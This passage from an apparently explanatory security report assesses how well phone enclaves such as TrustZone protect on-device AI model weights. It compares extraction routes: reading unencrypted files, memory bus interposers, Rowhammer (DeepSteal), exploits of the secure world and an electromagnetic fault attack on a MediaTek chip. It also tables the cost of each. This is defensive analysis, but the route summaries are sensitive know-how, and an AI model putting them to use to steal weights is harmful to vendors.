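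The remedy is a minimum version number for each application, stored where Android can't lower it. The secure operating system refuses any older version. Phone makers have to raise the number whenever they fix a serious flaw, and the study suggests that many did not. A model vendor can't raise it for them, but it can use attestation to refuse phones with known weaknesses, if the attestation covers the relevant software. It would then lose the customers who own those phones.

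Attacks that get past isolation are a particular problem for models because every customer receives the same weights, so a thief can choose the weakest phone that the vendor supports. Encrypting the model with a different key for each phone doesn't help once the thief can read the weights that one phone's enclave has decrypted.

### Physical access to memory

TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so a thief could in principle record the weights as they travel between the processor and the memory chips, without finding any software flaw.

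Nayan and colleagues describe the Hermes attack, which recovered a whole model from the unencrypted traffic between a computer's processor and its graphics card. Phones have no such link, and no memory socket that would take an interposer like the one in TEE.fail. In many phones, the memory sits directly on top of the processor, joined to it by hundreds of tiny soldered connections. A thief would have to separate the two, connect equipment between them and keep the phone working at full speed. This looks feasible for a specialist laboratory but is far beyond a hobbyist's abilities.

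Rowhammer attacks reach memory through software, by reading the same rows very rapidly. This can change bits in neighbouring rows, and the pattern of changes can reveal what those rows contain. The DeepSteal attack used these patterns to learn some bits of a model's weights, then trained a substitute model to fill in the rest. Nayan and colleagues reproduced the published results but couldn't try the tool on models from real apps because it supported only four hardware architectures, all outdated.

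Attacking the phone as it starts may be easier than reading its memory chips. In December 2025, researchers at Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency storage devices, reported using electromagnetic pulses to disturb a MediaTek Dimensity 7300 phone chip during startup. A well-timed pulse made the chip run their code at EL3, its highest privilege level. At most about 1% of attempts succeeded, but they could try about once a second, so success took minutes. Code at that level can bypass TrustZone's protections, and a software update can't change the read-only program that the pulses disturb. MediaTek replied that the chip was not meant to resist such attacks.

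Encrypted memory would stop a thief from simply recording the weights, but it would not stop an attacker who controls the processor at EL3, because the processor has to decrypt the memory to use it.

### What the attacks cost

The table below compares the effort these attacks take with that of copying a model that has no enclave. The entries show only the rough scale, because the published studies used very different models and devices.

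| Method | What the thief needs | Time or effort | What the thief gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an unencrypted model file | The app and free software | Minutes | Exact copy |
| Read an ordinary app's memory | A rooted phone and free software | From minutes to days; sometimes fails | Exact copy |
| Train a copy from the answers | Access to the model, suitable inputs and computers for training | Thousands of queries or more | Approximate copy |
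| Measure emissions | A laboratory probe, an identical device and knowledge of the structure | Days of measurement, then minutes per weight | So far, parts of small models |
| Exploit the secure world | A suitable flaw and an expert | Probably weeks or months at first, then minutes | Exact copy |
| Attack the startup process or memory chips | Special equipment and an expert | Probably months at first; startup attacks are then quick | Exact copy, in principle |

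An enclave would most hinder casual thieves and people who copy models in bulk. Nayan and colleagues could read nearly half of the models in their collection just by unpacking apps. With enclaves, a thief would have to find a working attack for each type of phone, and few people would do that for a 5-megabyte image classifier.

A competitor that wants a small classifier may find it cheaper to train a copy on the model's answers than to break into an enclave, and no form of isolation prevents this copying. If it wants the exact weights of a large language model, its best route is probably to exploit a software flaw, because measuring billions of weights is impractical and a copy trained on answers may be noticeably worse.

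An enclave is least likely to stop a skilled attacker with a large budget. Face++ charged up to $200,000 a year for an offline licence, enough to pay an expert to spend months attacking one phone. The attacker needs to succeed only once, and can then sell or publish a copy of the model that runs on any device.
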